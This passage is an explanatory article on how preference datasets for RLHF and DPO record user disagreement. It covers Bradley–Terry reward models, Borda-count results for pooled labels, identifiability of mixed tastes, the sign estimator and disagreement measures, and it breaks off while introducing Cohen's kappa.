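# Representing diverse user preferences in preference datasets for alignment

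## How preference data are made and what one binary label records

A preference dataset contains prompts, candidate answers, and records of which answer someone preferred. Developers use these datasets late in training a chat assistant, once the language model can already write fluently and follow requests. Most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or tactful, so developers use people's choices as a training signal. For most pairs of answers, a single annotator, usually paid, makes the choice. The dataset stores it as a binary label, which records that A beat B but not how strongly the annotator preferred A, why, or how many people would have chosen B.

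The tuned model then answers a large and varied public. Users differ in stable ways in what they want from an answer, which researchers call preference heterogeneity, and a single annotator can represent only some of them. Researchers studying diverse preferences try to find out how much of this variation is missing from the usual data, how to record more of it, and whether a language model can stand in for people whose preferences were not collected.

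### From a prompt to a tuned model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: teach a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

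Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and the pair entered the data as a prompt, a winner and a loser. The annotator may have cared about accuracy, the fuller sentence or the advice, but the label is the same in each case.

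Annotators often give developers more information than the training uses. They commonly rate a pair of answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and some early projects used eight points to prevent ties. Lambert notes that developers still reduce these grades to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. One contractor's ranking of nine answers could become 36 binary labels, one for each pair. Most comparisons had a single labeller because of cost. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second labeller would have reversed the label on roughly one comparison in four.

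The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

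Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training then minimises the log loss, which for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points lower.

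In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high scores. A penalty, with a weight τ, holds it near its starting point so that it does not exploit flaws in the reward model. Liu and colleagues give the best possible result of this tuning in closed form, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model:

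$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model by turning this formula around. If the best language model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the language model: it equals τ times the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can apply the log loss to the language model directly, writing β for τ:

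$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

DPO is simpler to run than RLHF with a separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption and uses the same binary labels, so it cannot recover information that the labels leave out.

### Seven users out of ten

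Imagine a user who asks how to reply to a friend who has cancelled dinner for the third time. Answer A is short and blunt, answer B long and gentle. Ten users read both, and seven prefer A. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, hold that a model should predict the aggregate preference p*, the share of n users who prefer one answer to the other:

$$p^*_{AB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\text{user } i \text{ prefers } A]$$

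Here p* is 0.7. A Bradley–Terry reward model represents that share as a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. How the dataset stores the ten opinions determines whether training can recover that gap.

| Record | What the dataset stores | Gap that minimises the loss on this pair | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's label | A (70% chance) or B (30% chance) | No limit, in favour of whichever answer won | The split |
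| Majority label | A | No limit, in favour of A | The three dissenters |
| All ten labels | A seven times, B three times | 0.85 | Strength and reasons |
| Soft label | 0.7 | 0.85 | Strength, reasons, number and identity of voters |

If the annotator is chosen at random, and A counts as 1 and B as 0, the expected value of the label is exactly 0.7, so the label is an unbiased estimate of p*. But a single label is a very poor estimate, because its standard deviation is 0.46 and 30% of the time the label is B, the answer most users rejected.

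The training loss behaves in the same way. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the expected loss on one randomly drawn label equals the loss on the full distribution of labels. In the dinner example, with Δ for the score gap, that expected loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and it is lowest at Δ = 0.85. Sampling adds variance to the training updates. The extra variance is zero where everybody agrees and grows with disagreement, so single labels are noisiest on the very pairs where the spread matters.

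Noise of this kind averages out over many pairs. If a dataset had a thousand pairs comparing a blunt answer with a gentle one, and a different random user labelled each pair, about 700 labels would favour bluntness. A reward model that treats those pairs alike will learn a reward gap of about 0.85, although no single record contains a proportion. Padmakumar and colleagues argue that binary choices fail to capture users' aggregate preferences. That is true of any one pair, but too strong as a claim about whole datasets.

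The recovery depends on conditions that real datasets may not meet. The annotators have to be a random draw from the users, which forty screened contractors are not. The model also has to pool similar pairs instead of memorising each verdict. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the effect of memorising on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with many human labels each. When they drew a fresh label for every image on each pass through the data, the classifier matched one trained on the full distributions (a loss of 0.505 against 0.510, measured on the human label shares). When they kept the same draw for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. A preference dataset with one label per pair resembles the second case. According to Lambert, reward models usually make only one pass over their data, which should limit the damage, though sorting images into ten categories is very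 different from judging pairs of answers. It is also impossible to tell from pooled single labels whether the same three users dissent every time, and theoretical work on mixed populations makes this limit precise.

If seven of ten users prefer A, a majority label records only A, so 0.7 becomes 1. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so nothing in the data keeps the model's predicted probability at, say, 0.85. If the model becomes 99% confident in A, its average loss against the ten users is 1.39, more than double the 0.61 of a model that predicts 70%. Hiring more annotators makes this worse, because majority labels then look more unanimous. When 70% of a large population prefers A, a panel of three returns a majority for A 78% of the time, a panel of five 84%, and a panel of 101 almost always.

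Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a version of this for simple classifiers. With m labellers per item, training on majority votes inflates the scores by a factor that grows like √m. Training on every label gives a calibrated model, one whose predicted proportions match the observed ones. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's CIFAR-10H results are consistent with this, with a calibration error of 0.082 after training on majority votes and 0.019 with soft labels. In Cheng and colleagues' basic model, precision depends on the total number of labels, so one label on each of ten items gives about as much precision as ten labels on one item. This is a reasonable argument for single labelling on a fixed budget, but it assumes that all labellers share one underlying rule and differ only by chance or in reliability. That assumption fails when labellers have different preferences.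 Cheng and colleagues also show that if the assumed link between scores and choices is wrong, a larger panel still helps a majority-trained model to pick winners, while a model trained on every label stops gaining from extra labellers.

Under the log loss, seven labels for A and three for B are equivalent to one soft label of 0.7. The soft label omits the number of voters, which matters when the ten users represent a larger population. Seven votes out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 0.4 to 0.9, while 700 out of 1,000 are compatible with a range of 0.67 to 0.73. Without user identifiers, nobody can check whether the people who wanted gentleness in this comparison also want it in others.

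Combining votes into a single hard label is still more common than using soft labels, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which describes soft labels as a way to preserve valid disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) derives soft labels for the MultiPref dataset by counting "clearly better" and "slightly better" each as one vote, and a tie as half a vote for each side. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) could use only a small part of one dataset, because most of its comparisons had a single labeller. The last two papers also include data in which reward models supply the votes, so a soft label may not describe people's preferences.

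### What "diverse" can mean

A p* of 0.7 does not determine how a model should answer. "Diverse" covers several aims, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that success at one does not show success at another.

One aim is to predict how the population splits. A reward model does this if it gives the blunt answer a 70% probability of being preferred when 70% of people prefer it. A language model does this if it expresses each position as often as the public does, which the survey calls distributional pluralism. For example, if the public splits 50%, 30% and 20% among three positions on whether a city should expand its car-free streets, the model gives those positions at the same rates.

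Serving each person means giving the blunt reply to seven users and the gentle one to three, which requires some knowledge of who is asking. (A related task, steerable pluralism, requires the model to follow a stated perspective, such as priority for people with limited mobility.) A model can predict the overall split perfectly and still fail to serve each person. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts that 50% of users overall prefer A.

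The third aim is to cover several acceptable answers, which the survey calls Overton pluralism. On car-free streets, the reply would present the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is, regardless of how many people hold each view. On the cancelled dinner, it might offer both a blunt draft and a gentle one. Neither A nor B offers both drafts, so no label on this pair, hard or soft, can reward doing so.

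Tuning can also nearly eliminate an answer that a minority of users prefer, even when the reward model predicts the split correctly. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the reward model has the correct gap of 0.85, and the penalty weight τ is 0.1. By the closed form above, the odds of A over B after tuning are 7/3 to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. The tuned model almost never writes B, although three users in ten wanted it. It would reproduce the seven-to-three ratio only at τ = 1.

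Before improving the data, someone therefore has to choose whether the target is an average, a subgroup, a personal or a robust combined preference. Liu and colleagues regard this choice as the central statistical challenge, ahead of fitting a richer model. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average labeller's preference was always the right target. For text that mostly affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to labellers from that group.

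### Why developers turn to synthetic judgements

Collecting ten labels per pair costs ten times as much as collecting one. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A synthetic label, which a language model produces in place of a person, costs less than a cent. Ten labels on each of 100,000 pairs would therefore cost at least a million dollars from people and under ten thousand from a model. The gap has widened since 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for a synthetic one.

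Many developers already use a language model in place of a single annotator. To represent a population, they can query the model repeatedly, or tell it to judge as people from different backgrounds would, and count its judgments as if they were votes from different people. Padmakumar and colleagues chose repeated queries because re-annotating existing datasets would cost too much. They collected ten synthetic judgments and used the level of agreement among them to set a margin term in the training loss.

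Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. Accepting more bias for less noise can suit a developer who only wants to know which answer is better. It is less clearly suitable for estimating p*, because some of the apparent noise in human labels is the disagreement that p* measures. If a model returns the same verdict ten times, the dataset records a 1 where labels from ten people might have averaged 0.7, and further samples from the same model will not correct it. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves describe mixed evidence that language models approximate the variety of human preferences better than individual annotators do.

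## What theory says pairwise choices can reveal about a mixed population

Pooled single labels can show how users split on a pair of answers, but not who dissents or how strongly. Several groups of theorists have studied how much more any training method could learn from anonymous labels, which are stored without a record of who gave them. They usually assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. The limits they find therefore come from the kind of question annotators answer, and more labels of the same kind would not remove them.

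### Pooled learning ranks answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. In most preference datasets, the annotator's identity is hidden context. Each annotator has their own utilities, numbers for how much they value each answer, but the reward model must give each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

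The Borda count of an answer is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the candidate set. If p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as one half, then for a candidate set of N answers

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the scores that minimise the training loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the Bradley–Terry loss this means that, for every answer a,

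$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is N times the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r(a), and it is the same function of r(a) for every answer because the sum always runs over the whole candidate set. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

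The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that each answer's score can vary freely. A real reward model has to generalise from sparse comparisons, so it follows Borda count only approximately. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, which skips the reward model, also follows Borda count. The higher an answer's count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

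### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose 80% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 20% prefer B by 10 units. If each person's less preferred answer has a utility of 0, mean utility is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 for B. Pooled learning still ranks A first. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 80% of the labels and has a log-odds lead of log 4, or about 1.39.

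The result is the same if annotators choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. People in the majority then pick A 73% of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so A wins about 58% of the labels. A therefore leads by 0.34 in the fitted reward, although B leads by 1.2 in mean utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this kind of error has no upper limit. If 70% of people prefer one answer by 1 unit, learning from pooled labels picks that answer however much the other 30% dislike it.

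In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The majority gains a little convenience, while low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

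Siththaranjan and colleagues use two small populations to show that no algorithm can always recover mean utility from pairwise labels alone. In both, everyone gives A a utility of 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so the mean for B is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so the mean is −1. If people pick their favourites, half of the labels favour B in both populations. Any algorithm must therefore give the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them. This limit also applies to the distributional reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, which output a range of scores for each answer.

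Pooled learning orders answers by mean utility if, apart from a mild technical requirement, people's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. This might be roughly true of two competent summaries that differ in small matters of taste, but it is false of Pell Grant advice, which matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

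It is less obvious that B *should* win in the 80/20 case. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Mean utility in the Bradley–Terry model also treats consistency as if it were strength of feeling. A preference of 10 units means only that the person picks B 99.995% of the time, and someone could be that consistent about a trivial matter, such as British spelling.

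A developer who wants the strength of preferences to count should therefore ask annotators about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical utilities by least squares recovers the mean utility, even when annotators differ. In practice the numbers would be ratings, and the developer would still have to assume that one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

### The choice of candidate answers changes the ranking

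A majority can also prefer the answer with the higher mean utility in every pair, and pooled learning can still get the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers:

| Answer | Utility | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

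Answer a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%, but b beats c by 90% to 10%. Answer b therefore ranks first, with an average win rate of 65% against 60% for a. If annotators had compared only a with b, a would have ranked first.

The order of a and b depends on how often c appears. If c makes up a share q of the candidate answers, the Borda count of a minus that of b is 0.1 − 0.4q, so b overtakes a once c exceeds a quarter of the candidates, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a particular problem for language models, which often write the same answer in several slightly different ways. A few extra paraphrases of c would be enough to change whether the reward model scores a or b higher.

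Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treating political groups as types of user and estimating each group's rewards from its answers. In 306 questions, some change in how often each option appeared in comparisons would alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it would alter the winner. Half of the reversals needed only a modest departure from equal sampling (a total variation distance below 0.23, meaning that less than 23% of the sampling probability moves between options). These results show that the effect can occur without contrived preferences, but they do not show how common it is in preference datasets, because survey options differ from chatbot answers.

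Borda count also favours compromise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium summaries, but the medium summary beats each of them in 50.3% of comparisons, so Borda count ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A compromise might be what a developer wants for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, but it is a poor basis for deciding which styles to offer.

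Taking a majority vote on each pair before training gives a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. It would rank answer a first in the table above, but it treats a win with 51% of the vote the same as a win with 99%. It also still picks A in the 80/20 case.

Annotators can also exploit the Borda count. If more than 10% of all annotators like a best but falsely report that they prefer c to b, then a overtakes b. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who rate answers to change a product might have one.

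These results give developers a reason to record how they generated the candidate answers and how often each pair appeared. People who use the dataset later can then reweight the comparisons or merge near-duplicates. They also need these records to tell how much of a ranking comes from people's preferences and how much from the sampling.

### Opposite tastes can look like indifference

Mean utility is one summary of a mixed population, but a developer who wants to serve different groups needs to know what the groups are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one binary answer from each person cannot reveal the groups, even with infinitely many people.

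They assume that rewards are linear. Each answer has a list of features ψ, such as how gentle or how detailed it is, and each person has a list of weights β, so that the reward is the weighted sum β·ψ. Now suppose half the population has tastes β and the other half has exactly opposite tastes, −β. For two answers whose features differ by d, the share who choose the first is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\beta\cdot d)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot d)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

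because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). People who do not care at all have β = 0, and they also split 50–50 on every pair, because σ(0) = ½. The two populations produce identical data whatever answers they compare and however strongly the first population feels.

The problem is not confined to even splits. Suppose 70% of users like gentle replies and 30% like blunt ones just as strongly. With t for the strength of the preference on some pair, the share choosing the gentler reply is

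$$0.7\,\sigma(t)+0.3\,\sigma(-t)=0.3+0.4\,\sigma(t)=0.4\,\sigma(t)+0.6\times\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The last expression describes a population in which 40% of users like gentleness and 60% are indifferent. A developer could serve this second population well with one gentle style. In the first population, the same style would disappoint three users in ten, and the developer could not detect this from any set of anonymous binary labels.

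### What a third answer adds

Asking each person to choose the best of three answers can separate these populations. Take a gentle reply with feature value 1, a neutral one with 0 and a blunt one with −1. Half the users have β = 2 and half have β = −2. Under the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to several options, each person picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\psi}$, so the share who choose the neutral reply is

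$$\frac{1}{e^{2}+1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.117$$

When people choose among the three replies, the neutral one wins about 12% of the time in both halves of the population, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. Comparing only two replies at a time never reveals that the neutral one is nobody's favourite.

A single set of three answers is not enough to pin down the population. If 34% of people are indifferent and the rest split evenly between β = 5 and β = −5, the neutral reply also wins about 12% of the time. Moving the gentle and blunt replies closer together separates the two cases, as the third row of this table shows:

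| What the dataset records | Everyone indifferent | Half β = 2, half β = −2 | 34% indifferent, the rest split between β = 5 and β = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One binary answer per person: share choosing the gentler reply | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best of three, features 1, 0, −1: share choosing the middle | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Best of three, features 0.5, 0, −0.5: share choosing the middle | 33% | 24% | 16% |
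| Two binary answers from the same person, features 1 apart: share favouring the same style both times | 50% | 79% | 82% |

In 2012, Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved a general theorem in econometrics that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. With at least three answers to choose from, one choice per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes if several conditions hold. Rewards must be linear in known features. The features must vary continuously in every direction around zero, so that annotators see many kinds of contrast, including slight ones. People's tastes must be independent of the answers they see. Finally, very extreme tastes must be rare enough that the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) determine it, as they do for the normal distribution and most other common ones.

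Several of these assumptions are hard to meet with real data. There is no agreed list of the features that matter in a chatbot's answer. Independence fails if people write their own prompts and those who like gentle replies tend to ask about different things from everyone else. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and distributions that differ in theory can be very hard to distinguish with a finite sample.

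Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, between either two or three phrases. The researchers then ran EM-DPO, a training method that infers groups of annotators from their choices. For the two opposed personalities, accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% with two options, and rose to 58.4% for both with three. For the third personality, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the true personalities were known during training, accuracy was between 71% and 77%. The third option helped where the theory predicts, but it recovered only part of the missing information. Some of the gain may also have come from the fact that a choice among three options gives more information than a choice between two, even when everyone has the same tastes.

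Some developers already collect rankings but discard useful information when they split them into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did with the InstructGPT contractors' rankings. Under the standard model of rankings, which agrees with Bradley–Terry on every pair, splitting them makes opposite tastes look like indifference unless the training keeps track of which pairs came from the same ranking. Storing the whole ranking requires no extra annotation.

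### Two answers from the same person

When a dataset records who gave each label, binary choices can separate populations that the lemma shows are indistinguishable from one answer per person. Suppose each person answers two binary questions about different prompts, and each question offers a gentler reply and a blunter one whose features differ by 1. Someone with β = 2 picks the gentler reply 88% of the time, and someone with β = −2 picks the blunter one equally often. Either person will favour the same style on both questions with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. The phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences" in the subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong for such datasets.

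This works beyond the example. Apart from the constant ½, the power series of σ contains only odd powers:

$$\sigma(t)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{t}{4}-\tfrac{t^{3}}{48}+\cdots$$

Single binary answers can therefore determine only the odd moments of the taste distribution, starting with the mean. The product of two answers from the same person gives the even moments, starting with the variance. So two linked binary answers per person are also enough, in principle, to identify the distribution if the conditions of the three-option theorem hold and the noise in each person's two answers is independent.

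Learning one person's tastes takes much more data than learning how tastes are distributed. Chidambaram and colleagues show that learning an individual's tastes requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, which could mean thousands for a realistic reward model. A dataset designer who only wants to know the distribution can see the variation by giving each annotator a pseudonymous identifier and collecting at least two labels from each. If privacy rules out identifiers, the designer can ask best-of-three questions instead.

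### Why the average reward needs information about annotators

Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer whose single model has to serve everyone should maximize the average reward across users. They divide users into types, each with its own rewards. Their argument starts from the fact that adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices, so it should not change the combined ranking either.

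This excludes some familiar rules, such as max-min, which picks the answer that gives the worst-off type the highest reward. In the 80/20 case, adding 5 to the majority's rewards makes B the max-min choice, while adding 20 to the minority's rewards makes A the max-min choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only rules that meet this requirement are weighted sums of the types' rewards. Weighting each person equally gives the average.

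The proof covers only rules that combine the types' rewards for one answer at a time. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that Borda count passes the same test, because it compares each answer with others. Minimising the largest regret, which Chidambaram and colleagues prefer, also passes, because regret is the gap between a group's reward and the best it could have had, so the constants cancel. The average is a reasonable target, but developers are not mathematically required to choose it. Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question.

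They then prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous binary labels in general, even if people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. If we multiply everyone's rewards in a population by 100 and add indifferent people until the original members are 1% of the total, the average rewards stay the same. But 99% of the labels are then coin flips, and no answer can win any comparison more than 50.5% of the time. A larger multiplier, with proportionally more indifferent people, brings the win rates even closer to 50%, so no fixed number of labels is enough for every population.

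A small amount of annotator information allows a partial repair. Standard DPO in effect replaces the average of people's choice probabilities with the choice probability of an average person. The two differ when people vary, and the main part of the difference depends on the variance of their reward gaps. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap between two answers,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

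Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance from pairs of labels by the same annotator. They train a second model to predict how one person's answers to two different questions are related, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. In a small artificial environment with 40 possible answers, standard DPO favored the wrong answers, while the corrected version favored the right ones.

Shirali and colleagues show that if one representative of every type labels every pair, a developer can find the average ranking by keeping only the unanimous pairs and discarding the rest. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are $e^{S}$, where S is the sum of everyone's reward gaps. In the 80/20 case, a panel of four majority members and one minority member has S = 4 − 10 = −6, so unanimous panels favour B by about 400 to 1, which is the right answer by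 mean utility. This happens because the four people with mild preferences sometimes pick B by chance, while the fifth almost never picks A.

However, such a panel is unanimous only about 0.5% of the time, so the method discards more than 99% of the votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly on such panels and reliably finds the best policy must also ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the labels but requires the developer to know each annotator's type.

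A test of the unanimity method used a public dataset relabelled by three simulated types of user, who wanted long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a directly tuned model. The three simulated votes on each training pair were redrawn until they all matched. The comparison therefore leaves out the method's main expense, which is paying human annotators for every discarded round.

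Linking labels that come from the same annotator is cheap and useful. Having a full panel of annotators label every pair is expensive, and is worthwhile mainly if the training method can learn from disagreement.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep anonymous binary labels and instead assume that people's tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average, so that deviations of equal size in opposite directions are equally common. If the average person prefers A by 1 unit, as many people prefer A by 4 as prefer B by 2, since both are 3 units from the average. Normally distributed tastes, a standard assumption in economics, satisfy this condition.

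If users' deviations from the mean utility gap are symmetric, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher mean utility. When the mean gap is zero, the deviations cancel and the vote is 50–50. Any increase in one answer's mean advantage then gives it more than half the vote. Knowing which answer wins each pair is therefore enough to tell which has the higher mean utility, without estimating the margin.

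The sign estimator does this by replacing the log loss with a count of the pairs in which the model scores the rejected answer higher. That count does not change smoothly with the scores, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

The log loss can go wrong even when tastes are symmetric, because a single set of reward coefficients cannot reproduce a mixed population's choice shares on every pair. For linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, Aouad and colleagues show that standard training recovers a weighted average of people's tastes. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who picks one side 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for someone who picks at random, so people with the firmest preferences count least.

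Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas based on survey interviews with real people. For 43,834 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other. With 200,000 training examples, the angle between the learned weights and the true average weights was 41°, compared with 63° under standard training. The learned model disagreed with the average persona on about 8% of pairs, down from 12–13%. The personas' tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its symmetry assumption. It also did better than a method that used annotator identities to sort people into two, three or five groups, but that method had little data for sorting them, since each simulated annotator had labelled only five pairs.

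These gains do not extend to the 80/20 case, where the reward gap is 1 for most people and −10 for the rest. The gaps are far from symmetric around their mean of −1.2. The sign estimator picks A because the majority prefers it, even though the other option has the higher average reward. The symmetry assumption excludes cases like the Pell Grant example, where a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

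The developer also cannot detect this problem from anonymous labels on such a pair, because a population in which everybody mildly prefers A, by 0.34, would produce the same 58% share. If rewards are linear, the developer could in principle get around this by having annotators compare answers so similar that every gap shrinks by a factor of 100. The choice share would then be approximately one half plus a quarter of the mean gap, and A would win only 49.7% of the time. But distinguishing 49.7% from 50% takes roughly 110,000 comparisons for a single contrast between two kinds of answer. The sign estimator is an easy improvement for existing datasets without annotator identifiers. For a new dataset, collecting a second label from each annotator, or asking them directly how much the answer matters to them, would provide evidence about what the sign estimator has to assume.

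## How the spread of preferences is measured

Once a dataset holds several labels for each pair of answers, researchers can measure how far the annotators differ and whether a model predicts those differences. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data, because some summarise one set of labels while others compare predictions with people's choices. In the cancelled dinner example, seven of ten users prefer the blunt answer A, and three prefer the gentle answer B. Suppose that a language model, asked ten times for a synthetic judgement, picks A every time.

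### Votes on a single pair

The vote share p is the fraction of collected votes that went to A, and it estimates the aggregate preference p*. Variance and entropy ignore which answer won and describe only how divided the vote was:

$$\text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The variance is half the probability that two votes drawn at random with replacement differ. Entropy measures, in bits, how hard it is to guess a randomly drawn vote. Both are zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split, when the variance is 0.25 and the entropy is 1 bit.

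| Measure | Ten users, 7–3 | Ten synthetic judgements, 10–0 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share for A | 0.7 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |

Small panels distort all three measures. If users are split 50–50 on every pair in a dataset, three annotators will all pick A on one pair in eight and all pick B on another one in eight, so a quarter of the pairs will look like consensus. Five annotators would be unanimous on 6% of the pairs, and ten on 0.2%. A 3–0 vote for A is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as few as 29% of users preferring A.

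Small panels also understate the average variance. With m independent annotators, the expected measured variance is (m − 1)/m times the true variance, so a panel of three understates it by a third on average. Multiplying by m/(m − 1) corrects the average over many pairs, but it cannot identify which pairs with unanimous labels would divide a larger population. A dataset with one label per pair cannot be corrected this way, because every measured variance is zero.

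### Agreement across a dataset

For a whole dataset, the simplest measure is the percentage of labels on which two annotators agree. Annotators who chose at random would still agree on some items, so researchers usually subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators who label the same items:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

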